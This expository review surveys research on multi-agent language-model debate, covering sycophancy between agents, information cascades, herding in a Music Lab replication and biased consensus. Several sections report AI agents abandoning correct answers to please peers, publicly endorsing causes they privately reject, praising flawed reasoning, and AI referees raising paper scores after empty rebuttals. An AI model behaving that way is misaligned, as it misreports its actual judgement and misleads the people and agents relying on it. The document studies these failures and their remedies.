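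Such caution can still help if the agent is right often enough. Suppose an agent disagrees with six unanimous peers and one side is correct. Step-by-step reasoning prevents the agent from abandoning about 27 of every 100 correct answers, but it also prevents about 20 corrections for every 100 wrong answers. It helps overall only if the agent is right in more than 42% of these disagreements. An agent facing six peers of similar ability will usually be right less often than that, unless the peers share a mistake. The 42% threshold is a rough estimate because step-by-step reasoning also affected which questions the models got right at first.

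Qu and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step prompt fails because the agent's first argument stays in the conversation and the agent keeps following it. With six correct peers, the share of wrong agents that kept their first answer rose from 27.4% to 50.3%. Reflection mostly sent agents back to their first answer. It reversed 47.9% of harmful revisions and 29.8% of beneficial ones, so agents could partly tell the two apart, but not well enough to protect the corrections.

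Hao and colleagues told agents to change their answer only if they could identify a concrete reason why it was wrong and the alternative was better. The first test covered 294 cases in which the agent started with a correct answer and was at high risk of abandoning it. Harmful revision fell from 52.7% to 39.1%, and accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57.1%. But Hao and colleagues had used the answer key to select agents that were already right, so making those agents less willing to change could only help.

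For the second test, a statistical model that did not use the answer key picked the 20% of all 5,200 pairs in which the agent seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer. With the new instruction, harmful adoption in this group fell by 1.4 percentage points, beneficial adoption by 2.1, and switches between wrong answers by 5.5. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which could be due to chance.

The selection model was much better at predicting which agents would change their answers than which would be harmed by changing. Given one agent that adopted a peer's answer and one that did not, it ranked the adopter as the higher risk 80% of the time. A version trained to identify harmful adoptions was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's inputs included the agent's confidence and the number of peers on each side, but not whether either answer was correct.

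Both papers conclude that agents need some independent check on the answers. In Ma and colleagues' repaired workplace, the system provided this check by comparing each proposed cause with the logs. For exam questions, Qu and colleagues suggest having the agent look for concrete evidence for and against each peer's answer before it changes its own, but they have not tested whether agents would still make beneficial revisions under this procedure.

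## Sycophancy between agents

In the outage example, agent B objects that the payment failure came before the vendor's outage. Suppose agent A replies, "You're right, it wasn't the vendor." A may have seen that the objection is sound, or it may be showing *sycophancy*, which is excessive agreement with another party at the expense of the agent's task. A's task is to find the cause, so its agreement is excessive if it would have agreed whatever the log contained and however little B knew. The term describes a tendency to agree, whether or not the model wants approval, and researchers dispute where that tendency comes from.

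### Other ways of giving in

If A opens the log, finds the failure at 14:11 and drops its explanation, B has persuaded it honestly. If A cannot open the log but knows that B has read it, A may be right to defer, because B is more likely to know when the payments failed. In both cases, A agrees because it has evidence that B is right.

Conformity overlaps with sycophancy. An agent that knows little about a question and follows five competent peers is conforming, but its answers probably improve, so it isn't sycophantic. Sycophancy can also occur without a group, since one insistent critic may be enough, and without a change of answer. If agent B notices a mistake in agent A's reasoning but praises the reasoning anyway, B is sycophantic even though its own answer stays the same, and studies that count only changed answers miss this.

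An agent that yields because it is unsure is harder to classify. Suppose A is 55% confident that the vendor was to blame, and B, which is right about such questions 60% of the time, disagrees without giving a reason. If their errors are independent, Bayes' rule lowers A's confidence to about 45%, which narrowly justifies switching. But if A then writes "You're absolutely right", its message is sycophantic, because the other agents will think that B's objection settled the matter.

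An agent that agrees with everyone will sometimes agree with a critic who is right. Some researchers call this "progressive" sycophancy, and use "regressive" for cases where the agent gives up a correct answer. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI systems gave in to about 58% of challenges but went from right to wrong in only about 15% of interactions. Progressive sycophancy raises accuracy, but the agent's peers still can't use its agreement to judge who is right.

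Whether agreement is sycophantic also depends on the agent's task. An agent that has to negotiate a compromise isn't sycophantic when it compromises. If a designer tells an agent to please its peers above all, the agent is following its instructions when it agrees, and the fault lies in the design.

### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence would be a private answer that differs from the public one. After the debate, a researcher could ask A for the cause in a separate run that no peer will read. If A tells its peers "not the vendor" but privately answers "the vendor", B has not persuaded it. A single mismatch proves little, because models also change their answers by chance. The researcher would have to ask A privately several times and check that its public answer differs from the private answers more often than the private answers differ from one another.

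It may be rare for agents to publicly endorse an answer they privately reject. In Ma and colleagues' simulated workplace, reviewers published a cause they privately rejected in only 3 of 480 runs. But matching public and private answers don't rule out sycophancy, since a tendency to agree could change both.

Another test is to vary something that has no bearing on the truth, such as how insistent B sounds, or to remove B's reasons and see whether A still yields. An agent that yields equally often to sound and empty objections is not responding to reasons, but it could be incompetent rather than sycophantic, because an agent that cannot tell good reasons from bad ones would behave the same way.

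Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Too Polite to Disagree*, compare a model's answers with and without someone to agree with. The model first answers a multiple-choice question. In a separate prompt, a user names one of the wrong options and asks whether it is correct. The main score is

times the model endorses the user's wrong answer / times its own first answer differed from the user's,

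with both numbers counted over the questions where the two differed. If a model disagrees with the user on 80 questions and endorses the user's answer on 20 of them, it scores 25%. This is sycophancy towards users, not peers, and some of it may be honest doubt, since the user's opinion could be evidence. Judging one option is also a different task from choosing among four, so a model might contradict itself even without a user to please.

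### Peacemakers and troublemakers

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of an agent's assigned purpose in the debate. A sycophantic debater abandons a correct answer to match a peer's wrong one. A sycophantic judge repeats an answer because it sounds polished or confident, without assessing it independently.

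Their main measure, the *disagreement collapse rate*, covers debates in which the agents disagree at first and at least one is right. It is the share of these debates in which at least one agent does not finish with the correct answer. Where a judge decides, it is the share in which the judge chooses a wrong answer.

Without a judge, the collapse rate also counts debates in which no agent yields, so stubbornness can raise it as much as sycophancy does. Suppose only one of two agents starts with the correct answer in each of 100 debates. That agent gives in to its peer in 20, corrects its peer in 30, and both agents keep their answers in the other 50. The collapse rate is 70%, although the correct agent gave in only 20 times.

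Yao and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, on exam questions and common-sense questions. On the common-sense questions, collapse rates were 80% to 86% for pairs without a judge and 43% to 52% for groups of three. Adding a judge to the pairs lowered the rate to between 36% and 41%. Choosing at random between a right and a wrong answer would give 50%, so the judges did only moderately better than chance on these disputes.

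To measure sycophancy more directly, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read the debates and score each agent from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). Agents with higher scores abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. For judges, the correlation between the score and the collapse rate was 0.64. The 0.90 correlation is less impressive because Yao and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their responses to match others. An agent that often changes its answer would tend to score high on both measures, whatever its reasons.

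The scores were lowest in the first round and rose as the debate went on. Yao and colleagues recommend stopping after two or three exchanges.

They also used prompts to vary how agreeable the agents were, on a scale of eight levels. They told the level 1 agent, the "troublemaker", to put accuracy first even if it had to disagree, and the level 8 agent, the "peacemaker", to please the other agents even if that meant sacrificing accuracy. The troublemaker is an honest agent, unlike the debaters that Liang and colleagues told to disagree on every point.

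Pairs of Qwen agents scored between 81.98% and 83.87% on the common-sense questions across 45 combinations of levels, with the lowest score coming from two peacemakers. The ordinary prompt gave 83.62%, so the best combination gained only 0.25 percentage points. Pairs of one Qwen and one Llama agent scored between 78.95% and 82.06%, compared with 81.00% under the ordinary prompt. The gap between the best and worst combinations was widest, at 5.9 points, for a mixed pair on the exam questions.

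Yao and colleagues recommend combining peacemakers with troublemakers, so that agents challenge one another but can still accept a correction. Their results only partly support this. One of their three-agent groups did best with such a mixture, but the Qwen–Llama pair did best on the common-sense questions with two troublemakers. Choosing the best of 45 or more combinations on the same questions also favours combinations that were lucky. The evidence against pairing two peacemakers is stronger, though their lower accuracy is unsurprising because they were told to sacrifice accuracy.

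Making the judge more or less agreeable changed little, particularly in debates among three agents. Yao and colleagues conclude that this design is robust to a sycophantic judge. But the judge had to choose one of the debaters' answers, and when they disagreed, the instruction to please them didn't specify which debater to please. A judge facing one debater that flatters or presses it might be much easier to sway.

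### Weak peers and a reward for being right

Yielding should do the most damage when an agent's peers are less able. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tested groups of three agents running on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B, all small models from 2023 and 2024. The agents debated for two rounds on common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA), exam questions (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table shows the accuracy of each group's majority vote before and after debate.

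| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

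A weak peer can make debate more harmful even when stronger agents outnumber it. Debate lowered the scores of a group of three Llama agents by 3.4 to 4.4 percentage points, and replacing one of them with Mistral roughly doubled the loss on all three tests. But mixing abilities is not always harmful, since the group with one agent of each kind improved on two tests. Each figure averages five samples of 100 questions, so changes of one or two points could be due to chance.

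Across the groups, agents made more harmful revisions than beneficial ones. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no peer shared it. Sycophancy could explain this, but so could a reasonable inference that a lone dissenter is usually wrong.

The paper tried to separate these explanations by rewarding accuracy. Political scientists have found that people's answers to factual questions show less party bias when they can earn money for being right. The paper therefore told agents that they would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that their goal was to maximise the total. If agents were giving up answers they still thought correct, the payoff should have discouraged them. It did not significantly reduce harmful revisions, which in many cases increased.

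The agents may have come to think that their peers were right, which would not be sycophancy. Or the prompt may have been too weak to change a habit learned in training. The reward it promised was only text, since the model received nothing, and the ordinary prompt already asked for accurate answers on two of the three tests. The result shows that telling agents to value correctness is not enough to stop them from yielding, but it doesn't show why they yield.

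### A referee that yields to an empty rebuttal

Scientific peer review, in which referees score a paper and its authors can reply, provides a clearer case. Wang and colleagues had two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1, referee 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Each of the conference's four decisions, from rejection to selection for a talk, accounted for 25 of the papers. Each model scored a paper from 0 to 10 and criticised it, then received an automatically generated rebuttal that confidently contradicted the criticism but offered no new evidence.

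The average score rose by 0.53 points (0.42 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.65 for GPT 5.1). Wang and colleagues report that scores rose for 81% of papers and fell for none, though a caption in their paper gives the share of increases as 89%. For comparison, telling the referee that a paper came from a little-known institution lowered its score by an average of 0.72 points.

The rebuttals contained no evidence that could have given the referee a good reason to change its mind. Authors usually know their work better than a referee does, which might justify some deference, and a referee told that it has misunderstood a paper should perhaps look again. But authors can say this just as confidently when their paper is bad, and the referee had the paper and could check its criticisms. If it had reread the paper and withdrawn only unfounded objections, good papers should probably have gained more than bad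 ones, but rejected papers gained about as much as the best ones.

Wang and colleagues don't report asking the referee to score the paper again without a rebuttal, so something else may have caused some of the increase. Random changes alone would have lowered some scores and raised others, but a neutral request to reconsider could still raise scores if the model responds as if it had been told it was too harsh. The experiment also doesn't show how many rejections would have become acceptances. A gain of half a point matters most for papers near the borderline, and if every author sent such a rebuttal, the ranking of papers might hardly change.

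### Is training on human approval to blame?

Chatbots begin as *base models*, which learn only to predict the next piece of text. Developers then train them on examples of good answers and usually apply *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. If people like to hear that they are right, the model may learn to agree with them. It might then agree with other agents too, especially since their messages often appear where a user's would. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* raises RLHF as a possible cause, and Yao and colleagues think training that rewards agreement is a likely one.

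In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tested this explanation by comparing base models with their finished versions in four families of small models: Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. They used only questions that both versions could answer correctly without peers. They then gave each model arguments they had prepared in advance for a wrong answer. The prompt ended with the words "The correct answer is (", which forced the model to choose a letter.

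The comparison covered four model families and three ways of presenting the peers' arguments. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the base model followed the wrong answer at least as often as the finished model, which had received further training. Qwen showed the largest reported improvement from that training. When the peers' arguments appeared as Qwen's own earlier messages, the base model followed them 92.0% of the time and the finished model 37.9%. When the arguments appeared in a user's message, both models followed them 4.8% of the time.

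Training on human approval therefore cannot be the only cause, because base models have had none. But RLHF may still contribute. The finished models were trained both on examples and with RLHF, and one stage could have reduced the tendency while the other increased it. Kumarappan and Mujoo themselves cite a mathematical argument by Shapira and colleagues that RLHF amplifies a tendency already present in base models.

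It is also unclear whether a base model's behaviour is sycophancy. A base model continues text, and a document in which three experts choose A will probably go on to give A as the answer. Results for the finished version of Llama-3.1-8B suggest that it switches answers even when there is no one to please. The table shows how often it switched to the wrong answer on 400 humanities questions.

| What the model read | Switched to the wrong answer |
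|---|---|
| Three anonymous arguments | 36% |
| A user angrily insisting on the wrong answer | 44% |
| One unattributed sentence, "The correct answer is X" | 64% |
| Arguments from three named models, and a statement that all three agree | 76% |
| Three anonymous arguments, and a statement that all three agree | 81% |
| The named models' arguments, presented as the model's own earlier messages | 98% |

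An unattributed sentence had more influence than an angry user, which is hard to explain as a tendency to please users. However, that sentence begins with the words the model had to complete, so the model may have repeated what it had read. These percentages are also based on the model's internal state, not the letters it produced. Kumarappan and Mujoo counted a switch when that state was closer to the one typical of the wrong answer than to the one typical of the correct answer.

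### Where the peers' messages take effect

Kumarappan and Mujoo also looked for where in the model the wrong arguments take effect. Llama-3.1-8B processes text in 32 steps called *layers*, each of which updates an internal state and passes it on. The researchers ran each question once without peers and once with them. They then repeated the run with peers, but replaced the state at one layer with the state from the run without peers, a method called *activation patching*.

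The peers' arguments lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 76 percentage points. Replacing the state at layers 10 to 12 restored none of this, because later layers could still draw on the peers' messages. Replacing it restored 29 points at layer 14 and 67 at layer 16. From layer 18 onwards, the replacement recovered about 97% of the loss, so the messages must have had nearly all their effect by that layer. A finished Mistral model showed the same pattern.

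Almost all of the effect came from *attention*, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier in the text. The part that processes each position separately, where models are thought to store many of their facts, had no measurable role.

Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that peer pressure suppresses the model's normal reasoning and does not activate a special mechanism for sycophancy. To test this, they restored the normal values of the 100 internal features that the peers' messages had changed most, and the probability of the wrong answer fell by 21.9 points. Restoring only the features that the messages had weakened lowered it by 15.6 points, while restoring only those they had strengthened had almost no effect. But the probability of the correct answer rose by only 3.5 points, and most of the remaining probability shifted to other wrong answers. If these features carried the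 model's knowledge of the answer, restoring them should have made the correct answer more likely than it did.

Locating an influence also doesn't show whether it is sycophancy or persuasion, because a sound argument might affect the model's internal state in the same layers. Telling the two apart would require comparing these results with cases in which the model starts out wrong and its peers give it good reasons to change. Even then, a finding about models with 7 to 9 billion parameters might not hold for much larger ones.

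### Remedies

Some remedies change the agents' instructions. Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *CONSENSAGENT*, propose a system that revises the prompts during a debate based on how the agents interact. They tested it with three models on six sets of reasoning problems and report that it was more accurate than single agents and other debate systems on all six. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the agents became less sycophantic, because better prompts could also help them understand the problem.

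Pitre and colleagues say sycophancy makes debates longer, while Yao and colleagues say it ends disagreement too early. Both could be true. If two agents answer at the same time and each adopts the other's last answer, they swap positions and still disagree. If only one yields, the debate ends at once.

Kumarappan and Mujoo tried telling the Llama model to be sceptical of claims about what other models had said and to verify them itself. When three named models argued for a wrong answer, the model switched 76% of the time without this instruction and 11% with it. The instruction helped much less against the single unattributed sentence, where switching fell only from 64% to 50%.

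Changing one of the three peers to argue for the correct answer worked more widely. The switch rate fell from 76% to 5% when the arguments appeared in a user's message, from 98% to about 25% when they appeared as the model's own earlier messages, and from 98% to 44% when they came from a simulated tool. A bare statement of disagreement that named the correct answer produced 80% to 90% of the effect, so the dissenter's reasons added little.

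This dissenter is hard to provide in practice because the researchers used the answer key to choose its answer, and a designer who had the key would not need the debate. An agent told to dissent without knowing the correct answer can also do harm, as it did in Li and colleagues' groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents.

Kasprova and colleagues instead gave agents information about their peers. Six Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, judged a user's claim that a certain answer was correct, which was always false. Over five rounds, each agent saw its peers' verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect", without reasons, and could change its own. In some discussions, it also saw a label for each peer, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic", based on how often that peer had endorsed users' false claims in earlier tests.

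Labels from tests in which each model answered alone raised the accuracy of the majority verdict by 10.5 percentage points. The smallest Llama model gained the most, 22 points. On 15 new subjects, the same labels raised majority accuracy by 14 points. In a poster on the study, Kasprova and colleagues also report an 8.8% fall in the group's sycophancy towards the user. The labels shifted influence from the small Llama models towards the more reliable Qwen models.

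The labels are a kind of track record, and it makes sense to discount a peer that endorses whatever the user says. The scores need no answer key, only the model's own answer and the user's, which Kasprova and colleagues count as an advantage. But the scores work only if the user is known to be wrong. When the user is right, a model that drops its own answer has accepted a correction, and the score would count this as sycophancy.

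The gain in accuracy has a similar problem, because the user was always wrong and an agent that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. The prompt that introduced the labels also contained the phrase "the user's incorrect stance", which may have made agents more suspicious of the user regardless of the labels. Randomly assigned labels also tended to reduce sycophancy, though by less than the real ones. The real labels therefore seem to have helped, but some of the improvement may have come from that phrase. Repeating the test with users who are sometimes right would show whether labelled agents judge claims better or just reject more of them.

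## Agreement cascades

A group of agents can settle on a wrong answer even if none of them is sycophantic. In an *agreement cascade*, early answers shape later ones, which then count as further support for the early answers. Economists have shown that a group can reach a wrong answer in a similar way even when its members reason perfectly and care only about being right.

### Why everyone follows

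Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described agreement cascades in 1992. Suppose that many agents take turns saying whether a vendor caused a payment failure, and that both answers are equally likely at the start. Each agent privately reads a different record, which has a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer, independently of the other records. The agents hear all the earlier answers but don't see the others' records. When the evidence is evenly balanced, an agent goes by its own record, as in *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026).

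1. The first agent has only its own record and gives the answer that the record points to.
2. The second agent can infer the first agent's record from its answer. If their records agree, it gives the same answer. If they disagree, the evidence is balanced and it goes by its own record. Its answer therefore reveals its record in both cases.
3. If the first two agents disagreed, their records cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first. If both said "the vendor", the third agent says so too, even if its own record points the other way. Two records against one give odds of 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, or a 70% chance that the vendor was to blame.
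4. The fourth agent knows that the third would have said "the vendor" in any case, so it learns nothing from that answer. It faces the same choice as the third agent, and so does everyone after it.

Once one answer leads by two, every later agent gives it. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) calls this an *information cascade*, which it defines as an agent acting independently of its private signal (here, its record).

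To find how often a cascade is wrong, take the agents in pairs. The first two records are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. They disagree the other 42% of the time, and the process starts again. The probability *q* of ending in a wrong cascade is therefore

*q* = 0.09 + 0.42*q*, so *q* = 0.09 / 0.58, or about 15.5%.

Adding more agents does not reduce this figure. In about 99% of runs, a cascade has begun by the time ten agents have answered, and later agents contribute no new evidence. If 21 agents could read all of each other's records, the answer most records supported would be wrong only 2.6% of the time.

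Each agent reasons correctly when it follows the others, because the shared answer in a cascade is right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% for an agent that relies on its own record. But following hurts later agents, who never learn what was in the follower's record. Since the agents do not follow out of eagerness to please, making them less eager would leave the 15.5% error rate unchanged.

The result also depends on the order in which agents speak. When the first two records point to the vendor and the next two point away, every agent blames the vendor, but reversing the order of the records leads every agent to clear it.

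Agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If the first nine agents all blame the vendor, their answers provide only as much evidence as two records, so the probability that the vendor is at fault is 84.5%. A tenth agent that mistook the answers for nine independent findings would put that probability at 99.95%. Perfectly rational agents avoid this mistake, but language-model agents may not, and their confidence could then grow with every agent that follows the others.

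Small changes to the model can make wrong cascades more common. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) introduces cascades with a version in which an agent with balanced evidence tosses a coin. The second agent then sometimes copies the first even when its own record points the other way, and the rate of wrong cascades rises to 24.7%.

A slightly better first speaker can also do harm. If the first agent's record is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the second agent should follow the first even when its own record disagrees. All the later agents should do the same, so the whole group is wrong whenever the first agent's record is, which is 29% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the most senior from swaying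 the rest. By the same reasoning, if agents answer in turn, the strongest model should answer last.

Agents that trust their own evidence too much can help the group, because their answers reveal what they know. People seem to have this bias. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites a 2010 review of experiments in which people followed their own information more often than was best for them.

### What reasons add

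Cascades form in this model because an answer conveys little of the agent's evidence. Suppose the third agent says, "I'll go with the vendor, since the first two did, but my record points the other way." The fourth agent then knows of two records for the vendor's guilt and one against. If its own record also points away from the vendor, the evidence is balanced, so the agent follows its own record and the cascade ends. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that when agents can see all earlier signals, the group becomes almost certain to find the right answer as it grows.

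The third agent could help the others without voting against them, by reporting evidence against its own answer. A prompt that tells agents to defend their answers discourages such reports, as it does in a hidden profile.

Exchanging messages does not prevent a cascade if followers write new arguments for the answer they have adopted and leave out the information in their own records. A reader would then see many arguments that all derive from the first two answers. This is a real possibility, because Batra and colleagues found that the small models they tested had often settled on a new answer before writing any reasoning.

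Facts can also drop out of the discussion after an agent has shared them. Wan and colleagues describe the outcome as agents that "agree more while knowing less".

Even complete openness does not help when all the records rely on one clock that runs slow, or when agents running on the same model misread different records in the same way.

The usual debate procedure gives some protection against cascades because all agents answer alone in the first round. Their first answers therefore reflect their own evidence, and the 15.5% figure does not apply to them. Agents that speak in turn or see a running count of earlier answers lack this protection.

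### A theorem for language-model agents

Sharing a limited number of observations does not rule out a cascade either. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, proved this for a sequence of agents that each read a private text and try to identify the same unknown state, such as whether a user spreads hate speech. Their result rests on these assumptions:

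- There are finitely many possible states, and the agents choose from a fixed set of answers.
- Each agent's language model reduces its text to one of a limited number of readings. A separate program then applies Bayes' rule and picks the answer with the lowest expected cost.
- All later agents see each answer. In one version the readings stay private, and in the other the next *L* agents can see them too.
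- An agent that can see an earlier agent's reading ignores that agent's answer, so as not to count the same evidence twice.

In both versions, the belief that the agents form from public answers stops changing after a finite number of agents, and all later agents give the same answer.

Sharing some records should still make cascades start later and be more reliable. In the 70% example, suppose each agent can see the four previous records as well as its own. It would ignore all five only if the older answers favored one option by odds of more than 69 to 1, enough to outweigh five records pointing the other way. A cascade that started at those odds would be wrong less than 1.5% of the time.

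Jain and Krishnamurthy assume limited sharing because privacy rules, cost and prompt length often prevent agents from passing on everything they have read. They point out that even a single model can form such a sequence if it reads a long stream of text in pieces and can look back at only the last few. They also calculate when a system should stop giving up privacy or spending money for better information and let its agents herd. Under certain conditions, the best policy is to start herding once the shared belief crosses a threshold.

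The agents in the theorem follow Bayes' rule because a separate program does the calculation for them, so the theorem does not show that ordinary chatbots herd when they talk to each other. It would take an experiment to find out how a model behaves without that program. The model might rely on its own evidence more often than it should, which would keep giving the others new information, or it might treat every follower's choice as independent evidence, which would make a cascade harder to break.

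### The Music Lab experiment

In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment called Music Lab, in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs online. In some versions of the site, participants could see how often others using the same version had downloaded each song. The songs' success was more unequal and less predictable in these versions than in one without counts.

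In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with language models in place of people. They used 48 newly generated songs, so that no model could have been trained on them, and gave the agents only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music. It picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. The system updated the counts before the next agent began.

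The experiment covered 13 models released between 2024 and 2026, with 17 worlds for each:

- one independent world of 1,440 agents that saw no counts
- eight worlds of 720 agents with *weak influence*, where agents saw the counts but the songs were in random order
- eight worlds of 720 agents with *strong influence*, where the most recommended songs also came first.

This makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. Every world used a single model and started with all counts at zero.

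To measure how far visible counts moved a group from its independent judgement, Hashemi and colleagues used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

*D* = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is a song's share of all recommendations in a world with counts, *q* is its share in the independent world, and the sum runs over all songs. The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical. It does not grow in proportion to the change in shares. If two songs are equally popular in the independent world, a 60–40 split gives a divergence of about 0.02 and a 90–10 split gives about 0.37.

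The average divergence for language models was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. These ratios are not proportional to the number of agents that followed the crowd. Models also differed widely. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

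*Unpredictability* is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds with the same model and the same conditions. It was close to zero without counts, so independent groups produced nearly the same results, but it rose for every model with counts. The eight models that answer without reasoning first then averaged more than twice the human level. The five reasoning models averaged slightly above the human level, and three of them (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) fell just below it under strong influence.

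Early choices had lasting effects. In all 13 models, under strong influence, the choices of the first 30 agents in a world predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's appeal in the independent world did. The same was true of 12 models under weak influence. Among people, it was true only under strong influence.

A group can recover from a bad start if good songs are recommended more often later. Hashemi and colleagues tested this by comparing the ranking of songs in each half of a world's recommendations with the ranking in the independent world. In the human data, the second half matched the independent ranking better than the first half did in 15 of 16 worlds. Under weak influence, for example, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Among language models, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change under strong influence was close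 to zero. Longer runs might have shown more correction.

More capable models were less easily swayed. Under strong influence, the correlation between a model's score on a general ability index and its divergence was −0.85. Under weak influence it was −0.55, which just missed statistical significance. With only 13 models, we can't separate the effect of ability from that of other differences, such as whether a model reasons before it answers. The more capable models did not reliably correct themselves.

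The comparison with people is rough. People listened to songs and downloaded them, while agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People also chose how many songs to try, while agents were limited to four, which made them more dependent on the counts. When Hashemi and colleagues let the agents pick 12 titles, divergence and unpredictability fell, but the main patterns remained.

The experiment provides even less evidence about debate, since the agents exchanged no arguments. Song choice also has no correct answer, so a group that departed from its independent judgement did not necessarily make a mistake. The agents had to decide what to recommend to others, and a song's popularity is reasonable evidence of what others like. The results do show that seeing earlier choices can make a group's decision depend heavily on who happened to go first.

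### When a group locks into a bias

Agents in a debate usually revise their answers together, round after round, and small leads can grow in that setting too. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, models this with an equation that physicists use for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Suppose that agents choose between two answers, scored +1 and −1, and let *m(t)* be the average score after round *t*. If the agents have no preference of their own, a simplified form of the equation is

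*m(t+1)* = tanh(*K* × *m(t)*), with *K* = λ*z*/*T*.

Here λ is how strongly each agent tends to conform, and *z* is the number of peers whose answers it sees. *T* is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The function tanh keeps the average between −1 and +1.

The outcome depends on whether *K* is above or below 1. The table shows what happens in a group where 60% of agents start with the first answer.

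| Round | Share giving the first answer, *K* = 0.5 | Share giving the first answer, *K* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 69% |
| 2 | 52% | 82% |
| 3 | 51% | 93% |
| 4 | 51% | 97% |

When *K* is 0.5 the lead fades, and when *K* is 2 it grows until the group is nearly unanimous. In groups of 3 to 10 agents, chance plays a larger part and the change from one pattern to the other is gradual. When agents do have a preference of their own, even a slight one can decide which answer the group adopts. The equation does not depend on which answer is right, so a lead for the correct answer would grow in the same way.

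Okawa ran debates with 11 models and on two practical tasks. In the first task, ten agents running on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small 2025 model, chose stocks. At temperatures below about 0.5, their initial preference for American companies became a consensus within one or two rounds, and returns were lower than at higher temperatures. In the second task, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged which of two chatbot answers was better. At low temperatures, the group came to favour answers from its own model.

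Low temperature can also produce agreement that looks like conformity. Suppose a model picks one of two symbols 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1 it would pick that symbol about 98% of the time, because a low temperature exaggerates any preference. Ten copies would then nearly always agree without reading each other's answers. This cannot explain why bias grew between rounds in the stock task, but it may explain part of the agreement in tests that measure only the final round. Okawa's estimates are consistent with this explanation. The fitted value of λ was below zero for the GPT models, which suggests that they did not conform, yet GPT-4.1 Nano was one of the models that reached a biased consensus.

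According to the equation, designers can prevent lock-in by raising the temperature, letting each agent see fewer peers or mixing agents that behave differently. Okawa found some support for each. In groups of three copies of one model, the final average ranged from −0.7 to 0.5, depending on how strongly the experiment pushed the agents towards one symbol. In a group with one agent each from GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3, it ranged from −0.5 to 0.2. Giving agents different temperatures also reduced bias and improved results on both practical tasks.

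### Selective agreement

Okawa's equation depends only on how many peers give each answer, not on their arguments. A study of debates about the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part, supports a different explanation. An early version, *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025), named sycophancy as a main characteristic of the agents. The published version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025), concludes instead that agents converge because they are persuaded selectively.

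In a revised manuscript by Cau and colleagues, each population had 140 agents running on Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B, both small open models. The agents rated their agreement with a statement about the ship on a seven-point scale. In each exchange, one agent argued for its position and a second decided whether to accept the argument. The second agent's rating could move by at most one point.

Agents accepted arguments more often when the speaker agreed with the statement more than the listener did, which would not happen if they simply gave in to whoever was speaking. Mistral agents accepted more than 60% of arguments from such speakers, but as little as 20% when the speaker agreed less than the listener. Llama agents showed the same bias less strongly. Opinion also usually moved away from strong disagreement even when most agents started there, so the populations did not generally follow their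 initial majority.

This is good evidence against blind conformity, but it doesn't show that the agents responded to good arguments. Mistral populations came to agree with whichever statement they were given, whether it was that the ship was the same or that it was completely different. Sound reasoning about the ship could not support both conclusions. The agents may have resisted one another while deferring to the statement in the prompt, which would be sycophancy towards whoever wrote it. Llama populations were more consistent, since they agreed that the ship was the same and mildly disagreed that it was different.

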